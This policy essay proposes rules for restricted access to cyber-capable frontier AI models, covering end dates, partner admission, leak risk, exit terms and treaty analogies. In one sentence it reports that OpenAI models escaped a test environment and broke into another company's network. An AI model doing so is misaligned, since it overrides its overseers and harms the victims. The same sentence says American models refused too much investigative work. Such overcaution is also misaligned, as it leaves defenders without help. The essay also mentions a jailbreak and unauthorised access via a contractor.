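### An end date for frontier models

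For a model restricted because of its cyber skills, a sensible first term is three months. That is about the software industry's usual 90-day limit for fixing a flaw before publishing it, and slightly longer than the shorter window of Landolt and colleagues. The parties could renew once, for up to three more months. Six months would be close to the latest estimates of the open-weight lag in cyber, and in the worked example it does little harm even if it is somewhat too long. A capability trigger should still bring the decision forward if an open-weight model catches up earlier.

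Renewing a restriction should require a separate recorded vote. Two weeks before the vote, the developer and the testing body should publish how many flaws partners have found and fixed, how many users have installed the fixes, and how close the best open-weight model has come to matching the restricted one. They can give totals without identifying any unpatched flaw. If the number of repairs has barely risen during the first term, the parties should ask what a second term would change, and perhaps make renewal depend on funding for maintainers.

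A further extension past six months should require evidence of a different danger or an unusually large lead. Mythos Preview might have qualified because of its ExploitBench score. A biological restriction might qualify more often, since repairs don't reduce the danger in the same way, but the parties should still have to vote on each extension.

The clause also has to specify which restriction ends. Where a developer offers both a safeguarded and a more permissive version of a model, the end date should apply to the limit on public access to the safeguarded version. Identity checks for the permissive version can continue, because security teams can still get access by applying. The clause should not force a developer to release a model it considers unsafe, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI considered unsafe.

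To prevent an accidental lapse, the parties could allow a single automatic extension of two weeks if the testing body misses its deadline. They should not allow a second, because the party that benefits from delay would then have a reason to cause it.

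## Who should be admitted, and how should the group grow?

Even if a restriction lasts only three months, someone has to decide who may use the model during that time. In 2026, Anthropic invited organisations to join Project Glasswing, OpenAI vetted people and firms that applied, and US officials approved names for a list without publishing their criteria.

### Invitations, applications and an unpublished list

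Glasswing began in April with 12 named organisations, including Anthropic, and more than 40 others. In June Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing a Financial Times report, lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India and Japan among the countries. The resulting total of about 200 is the most recent public figure for the whole programme. Fewer organisations could use Mythos 5 that summer, and in August *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) put the number with approved access at roughly 100.

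Anthropic chose partners by how much damage an attack on them could do. For most of the June additions, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The test is sensible, but Anthropic applied it privately and, according to Bloomberg Government, declined to name the new members. A rural hospital could hardly have spent the previous two months lobbying the company for access, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that other organisations had.

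Growing by invitation is also too slow. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing's membership roughly quadrupled in its first eight weeks. Even at that pace, it would have needed another 40 weeks to grow from 200 members to 200,000, and an equally capable open-weight model would probably be released before then.

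In October Anthropic switched to applications, with three tiers of access.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
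| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a small testing firm without industry accreditation can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered as a business for at least a year, has two certified testers and public information about its services, and can document recent client work. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval, but the firm knows what to prepare. The effect of other criteria is harder to predict. An October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers the risk that someone could compel an organisation to give up its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

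The US government takes part in every review for the top tier. Glasswing members moved into that tier without new approval for current models, whereas newcomers have to list what they can't do with Red Team Access and show that they are authorised to test critical systems. Carrying members over saves work for everyone involved, but it also gives a lasting advantage to those who were invited early.

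IAPS considers OpenAI's programme less restricted than Glasswing because it is open to independent security professionals as well as companies.

Much less is known about the White House list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". De Mooy calls the selection industrial policy without accountability, and expects that researchers, small firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place. That may be too pessimistic, since individual researchers can now apply for Anthropic's lowest tier. But The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* argues that if officials must approve the partner lists, they control distribution in practice. A firm could meet all of an AI company's published requirements and still be refused access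 for unwritten reasons.

### How much risk does each new member add?

A larger group can repair more systems and is fairer to organisations that would otherwise have to wait, but it also gives attackers more ways in. IAPS points out that a restricted model is a valuable target whose security depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner. In 2026 there were reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview.

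Suppose that during a three-month restriction each partner has the same small chance *p* of letting an outsider use the model, and that one partner's failure doesn't affect another's. The chance of at least one leak among *n* partners is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Partners | Chance of a leak if *p* = 0.5% | Chance of a leak if *p* = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 2.5% |
| 200 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% |

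The values of *p* are invented, but they illustrate that if every partner becomes ten times safer, the group can grow about tenfold with no increase in overall risk. Strict security requirements therefore do more good than a low limit on numbers. Each new partner also adds less risk than the one before. When *p* is 0.5%, the 51st partner raises the chance of a leak by about 0.4 percentage points. The 1,001st adds almost nothing, so keeping out another hospital at that point protects hardly anyone, because someone has probably leaked already.

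The formula oversimplifies by treating ten leaks as no worse than one. The developer can close a misused account once it notices the misuse, but ten leaks mean more attackers to find, and some will have longer to work before they are caught.

The risk also depends more on how many people can give the model instructions than on how many benefit from it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background. A customer receives a suggested patch or an alert but can't ask for an exploit. A security firm that serves a thousand hospitals this way counts as one partner in the formula. The hospitals get only the functions the firm has built, but for many of them that will be more practical than using the model directly.

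### Which defenders should come first?

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue in *Beyond Glasswing* that access rules should widen the gap between defenders and attackers. They call this strategy differential access, a term they introduced in a 2025 report. It involves getting the model to defenders who could not otherwise use it, as well as keeping it away from attackers.

Ee and Kraprayoon suggest two ways to decide who gets access first. One is reach, which favours cloud providers and security firms because they can pass protection on to many customers. The other is consequence, which favours operators of energy, water, transport and communications because a failure there does immediate harm. They would also consider recovery time. A power grid with good fail-safes may be back within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days.

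These two approaches favour different organisations. Firms with wide reach can usually start work at once. Many hospitals and utilities have old systems and few security staff, so access alone won't help them much. Cost is another obstacle. IAPS estimates that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to consider paying for engineers who would work inside these organisations. IAPS wants the US government to negotiate access agreements that cover future models as well as current ones. This would especially help organisations such as water utilities, which would not have to secure access again after every release.

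A policy memo published with the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, publish criteria for trusted partners after public comment. Under the four criteria it suggests, a partner should have a specific role in protecting critical infrastructure, be able to keep the model secure, bring a public benefit that matches its commercial gain, and log its use of the model. A business relationship with the developer could not be the reason for admission, and partners would be re-evaluated periodically.

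The memo cites the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency set up in 2021 without publishing clear membership criteria. Its first members were mostly large cloud and security firms, and the agency's own advisory committee told it to explain how others could join. This is reasonable evidence that vague criteria favour well-known firms, but not that they made the collaborative less effective. Of the four proposed criteria, the one on commercial gain would be the hardest to apply, because there is no agreed way to compare a firm's profit with the public's safety. The other three describe the partner, not the model, so officials would not need to rewrite them for each release.

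### Admitting governments

Foreign governments have sought access for their own agencies, for companies in their countries and for their testing institutes. The G7 talks in June dealt with access for agencies and companies. On 15 June, three days after the Fable and Mythos shutdown, country representatives raised access for "trusted partners" with Lutnick at the opening dinner of the summit in France. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report based on diplomatic sources, said the partners could be countries or companies. Eleven days later Lutnick approved a list that contained only American institutions. By October Anthropic was working with the US government to make more organisations eligible in the United States and abroad, but it gave no date.

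The European Union wanted to study Mythos. On 1 July, the day after Commerce lifted its controls, a European Commission spokesman said the EU looked forward to more intensive talks with Anthropic about access through Glasswing. In the meantime, it had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The EU had also just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, but membership had not been enough to get it access to Mythos. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that strategic partners should be part of the process so that countries apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

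Britain's difficulty concerned testing. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with the UK AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The request was only for a delay, but the institute has typically tested models before their release. The report came four weeks after the Five Eyes ministers' commitment on timely access.

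The American policy would also undermine the specimen trigger clause, under which the UK institute takes over if CAISI can't start a review on time. The UK institute can't act as a substitute if it has to wait for CAISI to finish, so the US government would need to waive its priority in advance.

An agreement could handle the three kinds of access separately. Allied testing institutes could receive a model at the same time as CAISI, under the same confidentiality rules. Government agencies could apply to use the model for defence on the same terms as a bank or hospital. An allied government could vet its own companies using shared criteria, so an American developer would not have to judge whether, for example, a Belgian water company is genuine.

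### Should the most committed governments join first?

International agreements often seem to involve a trade-off between having many members and having demanding rules. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that admitting members in sequence eases this trade-off. The states most willing to cooperate start the agreement and set its terms, and others join later, when they are ready to accept those terms.

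A simplified example shows why the order of admission matters. Suppose seven governments are setting a security standard for trusted partners on a scale from 0 to 10, and their preferred levels are 9, 8, 7, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Raising or lowering the standard by one point takes a two-thirds vote, and each government votes for any step towards its preferred level. If all seven start together at 0, they stop at 3, because only four of them want to go higher and they need five votes. If the three strictest start alone, they settle on 8. They then admit the others one at a time, starting with the next strictest. The standard falls to 7 when the sixth member joins and stays there after the seventh joins, because the four members who want a lower standard are one vote short.

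This result depends on the two-thirds rule. With a simple majority, the seven would end up at 4 in either case. The later members also need a reason to accept a stricter standard than they wanted. Access to a frontier model could be that reason for as long as they can't download an equivalent.

The Wassenaar Arrangement admits new members and revises its control list by consensus. Under its founding document, members consider whether an applicant produces or exports arms or related industrial equipment, follows non-proliferation policies and has effective export controls. India joined in December 2017 as the 42nd member, after bringing its own control list closer to Wassenaar's. It had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the published criteria evidently left room for judgement. China blocked India's application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear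 exports, but had no veto at Wassenaar because it was not a member.

Requiring consensus for admission lets a single member keep out a qualified applicant for unrelated reasons. Wassenaar's members have some reason to be cautious, since they cannot expel anyone they regret admitting. An AI agreement with a workable way to remove members could let a two-thirds majority admit new ones.

The argument for admitting members in sequence is much weaker when the new members only use the model. A hospital that joins Glasswing can't vote to relax Anthropic's terms. Users can still ask for easier terms, and a developer that wants many users has to set requirements they can meet. Anthropic gave members with Defense Access, the less dangerous tier, until 15 December to adopt phishing-resistant logins, but required Red Team applicants to have them already. Governments that will vote on the rules should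 therefore join in sequence, but users can join as fast as someone can vet them.

### Does early access favour large firms?

Glasswing's first partners included some of the largest companies in technology and finance. They could find flaws in their own products before smaller competitors had the same tool, and some are now building Mythos into products they sell. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that when a government chooses who gets the most powerful models, it in effect picks winners in the market.

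Large AI developers have their own advantage because they have seen the White House framework. Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that officials largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. A new company planning its first frontier model has to guess what the government will ask for.

A good reason to give some large firms access first is that everyone else depends on their software. When Microsoft repairs Windows or Mozilla repairs Firefox, their competitors' employees are safer too. Choosing partners by lottery would be fairer to firms but would leave the public less protected. This reason is weaker for JPMorganChase, because a bank's repairs mainly protect the bank and its customers. It supports giving a security vendor early access to protect its customers, but it does not justify the sales the vendor wins from competitors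 still waiting for access.

Limits on commercial use can reduce this advantage. Anthropic's programme covers work on a member's own systems by default, and a member needs separate approval for each product or service it offers customers. A stricter rule could ban such sales until the restriction ends, but that would leave out hospitals that depend on outside vendors. It would be better to admit competing vendors at the same time, under the same criteria. Large firms would still have the advantage of being able to afford more use of the model, which an admission rule can't change.

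### A specimen admission rule

De Mooy proposes that government reviews of new models have a time limit, with release by default when it expires, written reasons, and an appeal to another authority. Most of this would also work for admitting partners, but default admission would be dangerous because an attacker could apply during a busy week and be admitted without anyone reading the application. Anthropic's arrangement is safer because it lets applicants for a higher tier use a lower tier they qualify for while they wait.

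The rule below assumes a three-month restriction. It first admits organisations that many others depend on, then widens the group twice without a vote. A party that wants to keep the group small has to win a vote to delay the next step.

The parties publish the criteria for access before the restriction begins. An applicant must show what it defends, that it can keep the model secure, and that it logs its use of the model for audit. Its size and any business it does with the developer do not count. For the first 30 days, access goes to qualified organisations whose software or services many others depend on. From day 31 it also goes to every organisation that holds an approval from an earlier model, and from day 61 to every applicant that meets the criteria. The parties may delay each step once, for up to 14 days, by a two-thirds vote with published reasons. The developer decides each application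 within 14 days and explains any refusal in writing. If the developer misses the deadline, an applicant whose identity it has confirmed may use the model through approved security products, but may not instruct the model directly, until the developer decides. A refused applicant may appeal to a reviewer who took no part in the decision and must rule within seven days. A participating government may vet applicants in its own country against the same criteria, and its approval stands unless the developer objects with reasons within seven days. Approval carries over to the next model for as long as the organisation meets the criteria.

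## How should members leave, and when should access be withdrawn?

An access arrangement can lose a member in three ways. A trusted partner may choose to stop using the model, a developer or government may suspend a partner, or a developer may stop taking part altogether.

A partner that leaves by choice mostly affects itself. A bank, for example, can move its code scanning to a cheaper model overnight without giving outsiders much warning. But a security vendor should give its customers notice, because hospitals may depend on the products it has built on the model.

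The developer usually decides whether to suspend a member's access, though a government can force a suspension. A leak is one good reason to suspend access. In April, unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview through an outside contractor, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). A developer can respond to such a leak by suspending only the contractor.

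When a developer stops taking part, the public bears much of the risk. Participation under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so a company could drop out a week before launching a dangerous model. The four commitments Anthropic made to the government in June have no end date or notice period. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), a cyber lawyer suggested that a developer has little reason to keep cooperating if it thinks the government's tests are wrong and officials still act on them aggressively.

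### What the June shutdown did to users

Nobody has yet left one of these arrangements in a public dispute, so the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best evidence of what sudden withdrawal does. Anthropic had, by its own account, deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and it switched the model off within hours. Its other models kept running, so most customers could fall back on Opus 4.8. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check first whether customer contracts, data rules or industry regulations allowed the substitute.

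Security teams had a bigger problem, because they were using Mythos for work that weaker models did less well. Even the National Security Agency, whose director decides which models the executive order covers, lost some of its access, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Some analysts heard about the loss only on 19 June, a week after the order. The agency may still have been able to use earlier versions.

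Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos kept access to Mythos Preview because Lutnick's letter named only the two newer models. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the wording of the export rule, not merit, determined who kept access. As a result, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release in April stayed in use, while the heavily filtered Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone. The accident was still useful, since these firms could keep working with an older model during the dispute.

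The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did worse. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* lists it among the organisations that lost access, but Outlook Business reported that Anthropic invited it and then had to turn it away. The second account fits better with Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, which dates the start of negotiations to late May. By the time ENISA could test Mythos 5, Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which the agency did not receive. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months in cyber skills, so a three-month delay used up at least two-fifths of ENISA's head start. The shutdown caused only part of that delay, as the two sides also spent months negotiating terms.

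### The open letter

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director asking the government to reverse its order. SC Media counted more than 100 signatories in the first days, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the number at nearly 150 by 16 June. The signatories, who included executives from Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it.

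Some signatories had a commercial interest, since Google sells access to Claude through its cloud service. But Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff on both sides of the dispute, told Axios that the problem Amazon had found did not look unique to Anthropic's models. Anthropic's later tests supported his view.

The signatories worried that, in the longer term, developers afraid of another order would remove abilities that defenders need. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's findings, argued that any fix would make the model less useful for defence. She was at least partly right, because Anthropic's new classifier blocked harmless requests more often. She also warned that no new frontier model could come out under such a standard. New models did come out within weeks, but Commerce never applied the standard to another company.

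### Why Anthropic could not cut off only foreigners

Even a passport check at login would have identified foreign nationals only in the simplest case. Greenberg Traurig points out that many requests reach a model through an API, a company's internal tools, autonomous software agents, or a product that one company sells to another.

Suppose a Canadian nurse at an American hospital uses a scheduling tool whose maker relies on Fable 5. Anthropic sees a request from the toolmaker's account but knows nothing about the nurse. The hospital knows her nationality but may not know which model the tool uses. The toolmaker might not know either, if its software switches automatically to the newest model. To comply, all three would have had to combine their records the same evening.

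Companies find it much easier to restrict their own staff by location. JPMorgan Chase followed Goldman Sachs in cutting off its Hong Kong employees from Anthropic's models, and heise online reports that both banks did so because of Anthropic's terms of use. A bank knows who works in its Hong Kong office and can close those accounts.

Even with perfect records, a ban by nationality would have split up security teams. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned in Bloomberg Government that it could slow patching and push people towards workarounds that are harder to see. Lutnick's partial exemption two weeks later avoided this problem by listing institutions and covering their foreign employees. Suspensions should also name the organisations or accounts affected, which a developer can identify within minutes.

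### Notice and reasons in the nuclear treaty

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member does not need anyone's approval, but it must give three months' notice to all other members and the UN Security Council, and describe those events. The notice period gives the other members time to persuade it to stay or prepare for its departure.

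North Korea invoked this clause twice. In early 1993 international inspectors asked to see two sites where they suspected it was hiding evidence about its plutonium. It gave notice on 12 March, then suspended its withdrawal on 11 June after talks with the United States, one day before the three-month notice period ended. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice. The other members have never agreed on whether that was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, having acquired much of the relevant material and experience while it was a member.

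The drafters could have closed the first gap with one sentence saying that a suspended notice lapses and a new one restarts the notice period. The second gap, what a state keeps when it leaves, is harder to close. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed in Resolution 1887 that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing. It also encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to demand their nuclear material and equipment back. Suppliers can ask for a reactor part under such a right, but not for what the state's engineers have learned.

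### Do exit clauses make agreements stronger or weaker?

Laurence Helfer, a professor of international law, argued in "Exiting Treaties" (2005) that the right to leave can make governments more willing to join. A government that is unsure how an agreement will work out risks less if it can leave, so it may sign sooner or accept stricter duties. Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties since 1945, so governments do use this right. Threatening to leave can also give a dissatisfied member more influence over the rules.

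Helfer also discusses the drawback of easy exit. A member can take the benefits and leave when its own obligations become burdensome, and the others, expecting this, will invest less in the agreement. Requiring notice and written reasons makes leaving harder without forbidding it.

The uncertainty Helfer describes is unusually large for frontier models, because nobody knows what the model after next will be able to do. A developer might well refuse to permanently promise to submit every future model for testing, but accept an agreement it could leave. Three months' notice would be long, though, since it would cover nearly two frontier releases. A notice period slightly longer than the usual 49-day gap between releases, along with a rule that the terms still apply to any model already under review, would stop a developer from leaving just to avoid one review.

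### Snapback, and who may trigger it

Under the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran, six world powers and the EU, the Security Council lifted its sanctions but allowed any participant to complain that Iran was seriously failing to keep its side of the deal. After a complaint, the sanctions would return within 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, a mechanism known as snapback. Russia could normally veto new sanctions, but it could not stop the old ones from returning if another permanent member vetoed the resolution to keep them lifted.

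Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, less than two months before their power to do so expired. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Russia and China refused to recognise the result. The United States had tried to trigger snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, but nearly all of the Council's members said a country that had left could no longer use the deal's provisions.

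An AI agreement could use snapback to widen access with less risk. For example, the parties might admit a group of foreign utilities on condition that the old limits return if one party reports a serious leak and the others don't vote to keep the wider access. This gives every party a great deal of power, and one with a commercial grudge could misuse it. Emergency suspensions should therefore have the opposite default, with access returning unless an independent reviewer confirms the suspension. The rule that a former member loses its power to trigger snapback is also worth copying.

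### What a former partner keeps

Snapback can restore a legal position, but it can't undo what people have learned. When the sanctions returned, Iran's engineers still had the enrichment experience they had gained. In the same way, a developer can close an account within minutes, but the former partner keeps every result it has saved. Many of the flaws that Project Glasswing found are probably still unpatched. A partner suspended for poor security may hold a list of these flaws in other people's software, and its poor security puts that list at risk.

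Exit terms can require a former partner to keep its list of software flaws secret, finish reporting the flaws to the software's makers, and then delete its copies. Because no one can fully verify the deletion, careful vetting at admission and logs of which flaws each partner has seen do more to limit this risk than any penalty after the partner has left.

A suspended partner can also switch to another provider. In their August letter, Senator Gillibrand and four other senators cited a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. That company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too much of the work. The senators also noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order, which is weaker evidence because many things affect share prices.

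Suspension therefore becomes a weaker punishment over time. A suspended bank that wants the best available tool is worse off for as long as Anthropic or OpenAI is ahead, but a suspended partner that wants to attack someone has to wait only until an open-weight model can do the same job.

### Should middle powers plan their exit from the start?

Before the shutdown, Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East argued that middle powers should prepare exit options from the beginning, so that they can recover from dependence on any one supplier. Middle powers here are countries with some international influence but no frontier developer of their own. Yadav expected the White House to tighten its control over access to frontier models, which it did in June. In May, a Singaporean minister had told parliament not to assume that the country would always get early access.

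Preparing to leave can be fairly cheap. A ministry can keep its data in formats that other models can read, test a second model on its most important tasks, and avoid software that works with only one supplier. For many tasks, the second model need not be as capable as the best available. A Council of the EU document notes that existing models, including open ones, can strengthen the Union's cyber defences. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* predicts that Europe will gradually move national security data to its own systems while businesses continue to use American technology.

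Suppliers can also help. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Microsoft promised European customers it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend services in Europe. Such a promise can't guarantee access during a lawsuit, but customers wouldn't have to bring the case themselves, as Legion LegalTech did in June.

Switching to a Chinese open-weight model creates a different dependence. Yadav points out that a free licence doesn't reveal the training data or rule out hidden weaknesses, and he expects American agencies to scrutinise firms that build on such models, much as they did users of Huawei equipment. Many customers had accepted those risks well before the shutdown. ORF Middle East reports that Chinese models' share of weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, rose from under 2% in October 2024 to over 45% in April 2026, and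 that price was a main attraction.

The case against planning for exit is that it weakens joint restraint. If every member has a good substitute ready, none will fear suspension, and they will bargain less seriously over terms they can walk away from. This objection is convincing for developers, because a developer that leaves can sell a dangerous model, but it is much weaker for users. A water utility with a second model ready doesn't make anyone else less safe, and for the reason Helfer gives, it may be more willing to accept strict security rules in return for access to the better model.

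One important exception is funding an open-weight frontier model as a fallback. A government that did this would also be giving the model to attackers, and would end the head start for every other member. Governments that want a substitute that strong should keep the weights to themselves.

### Specimen exit terms

The terms below let users leave easily but make it harder for developers to leave. They also separate a partner's misconduct from a weakness in a model's safeguards, which the June order did not. A way past Fable 5's filters was a poor reason to cut off Mythos 5 partners, because Anthropic had deliberately given them a version with fewer filters.

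If these terms had applied in June, Commerce could still have acted at once, but its order would have lapsed a week later unless it had persuaded a reviewer. On 12 June it had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Private parties can't impose these terms on Commerce, so the department would have to accept them or Congress would have to require them.

A partner may leave at any time but gives 30 days' notice to customers who rely on products it has built with the model. A developer may leave on 60 days' notice with written reasons. During that time it keeps existing partners' access open, and the terms continue to apply to any model already under review. If a party suspends or withdraws its notice, that notice lapses, and a new one starts a new period. The developer or a participating government may suspend a partner that leaks access, uses the model for unapproved purposes,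 fails the security requirements or refuses an audit, but not because of its staff's nationality. The partner first receives the evidence and has 14 days to answer or correct the problem. If there is credible evidence that serious misuse is under way or imminent, the developer or government may cut access at once. The party that orders this emergency cut names the organisations, accounts or model version concerned, goes no further than the danger requires, and gives reasons within two days, in confidence if necessary. The emergency cut ends after seven days unless a reviewer who took no part in the decision confirms it, and after 30 days in any case unless the ordinary procedure has led to a suspension. During any cut, a partner may finish urgent repairs through approved products that supply patches but do not write exploits. It also keeps the previous model unless its own conduct is the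 reason for the cut. A partner that leaves or loses access keeps unrepaired flaws secret, reports them to the software's makers and then deletes its copies. A partner that loses access may appeal at any time to a reviewer who took no part in the decision, who rules within seven days and can order the developer or government to restore access.

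## Can an ad hoc coalition keep renegotiating, or is a standing institution needed?

The specimen terms for reviewing models, admitting partners and handling exits all set deadlines that someone has to meet. For example, a tester has 14 days to report, and an independent reviewer has seven days to decide an appeal. CAISI already tests models, but no one serves as the independent reviewer. In 2026, even the negotiators changed from one dispute to the next.

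### How ad hoc coalitions work

*Ad hoc coalitions in global governance* (Reykers, Karlsrud, Brosig and colleagues, 2023) defines an ad hoc coalition as an autonomous arrangement that its members set up at short notice, for a specific task and a limited time. The countries that began fighting Islamic State together in 2014 are an example.

The main attraction of an ad hoc coalition is speed, because willing governments can start without ratifying a treaty, hiring staff or waiting for reluctant governments. But the coalition depends on its leading members staying interested, and new officials may have to work out what their predecessors agreed. It is also hard to hold to account because it often has no higher body to answer to. Hofmann, Karlsrud and Reykers (2024), in *Ad hoc coalitions*, argue that accountability measures for multinational peace operations are mostly hierarchical and applied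 after the fact.

The American access arrangements of 2026 fit most of the definition of an ad hoc coalition. Companies and officials put them together quickly, without a treaty, and usually around one model. But the arrangements had no time limit, so nothing forced the participants to decide whether to continue.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

In December 2002 a Spanish warship stopped a North Korean ship, the So San, and found 15 Scud-type missiles bound for Yemen. American and Spanish officials had no legal basis for seizing them, so they let the ship go. Five months later President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, a group of countries that would cooperate to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials.

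The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) describes a group with no secretariat, no budget of its own and no binding obligations. A country joins by endorsing a statement of principles, and experts from 21 members plan joint exercises. The initiative has nonetheless lasted more than 20 years. It grew from 11 countries to 116 by December 2025, when experts from 26 of them met for an exercise in Tokyo, according to AIDN's *APER Joint Statement*.

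It is harder to tell whether the initiative works. In 2005 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice credited it with 11 interdictions in nine months, but the Congressional Research Service notes that such seizures might have happened without it. Officials even disagree about whether to credit it with the best-known case, the 2003 seizure of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the State and Defense departments adopt measures of success. A later audit found that key agencies still had none, according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Report Calls for Revamped PSI*. State and Defense had plenty of staff, so the lack of a secretariat was not the only problem.

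The initiative's ship-boarding agreements are its most useful part for AI. The United States signed 11 between 2004 and 2010, including with Panama and Liberia, where many foreign owners register their ships. They typically give the country of registration two hours to refuse a boarding. The two sides negotiated the procedure once, so they don't have to bargain while a suspicious ship is at sea. Governments could likewise agree in advance on how long each has to object to a new trusted partner.

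In other respects the initiative has an easier task than an AI coalition would. Stopping one ship doesn't change the terms for the next, and members aren't competing for a share of anything. Members of an AI coalition would want something scarce from one another whose value would change with every model. The initiative's long history is therefore good evidence that a coalition can last without permanent staff, but weak evidence that it can keep renegotiating its terms.

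### When is a short agreement better?

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has studied why governments sign agreements that they expect to renegotiate. In the model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001), two governments would both gain from cooperating but don't know how an agreement will divide the gains in practice. They can sign one agreement for two periods, or they can sign for one period, see how the gains are divided, and then sign a second agreement that restores the division they intended. The act of renegotiating reduces the gains somewhat, and so does breaking an agreement early. Both governments dislike risk, so each will give up some of its gains to avoid being stuck with a poor share.

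The more uncertain the division of gains, the more attractive a short agreement becomes. But outside events, which Koremenos calls noise, also affect the results. When there is a lot of noise, governments learn little from the first period, and renegotiating is less worthwhile. In a longer version of the model, governments choose between a permanent agreement and a temporary one followed by a permanent one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began as a temporary agreement. Its members agreed to an initial 25 years, reviewed the treaty every few years and made it permanent in 1995. By then some early worries, such as that it would obstruct European integration, had proved groundless.

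A simpler example shows how the cost of bargaining limits the number of rounds. Suppose that access terms fit perfectly on the day the parties agree on them, then fit worse as models improve. The monthly cost of the poor fit starts at zero and rises by 4 units each month. Each round of bargaining costs 18 units in staff time, legal fees and delayed releases. If the parties renegotiate every *T* months, their average monthly cost is

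2T + 18/T.

| Time between rounds | Cost of poor fit per month | Cost of bargaining per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| 1.5 months | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 months | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 months | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 12 months | 24 | 1.5 | 25.5 |

The best interval here is three months. Meeting every month and a half, or about once per frontier release, would save 3 units a month because the terms would fit better, but it would add 6 units a month in bargaining.

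If faster progress makes the terms go out of date four times as quickly, the best interval between rounds only halves, and the total cost doubles to 24. Meeting more often is then not enough, and the parties also need to reduce the cost of each round. Suppose a standing body costs 5 units a month to run but cuts the cost of a round from 18 to 2.

| Monthly rise in the cost of poor fit | Ad hoc coalition | Standing body |
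|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 6 per month, a round every 6 months | 7 per month, a round every 2 months |
| 4 units | 12 per month, a round every 3 months | 9 per month, a round every month |
| 16 units | 24 per month, a round every 1.5 months | 13 per month, a round every 2 weeks |

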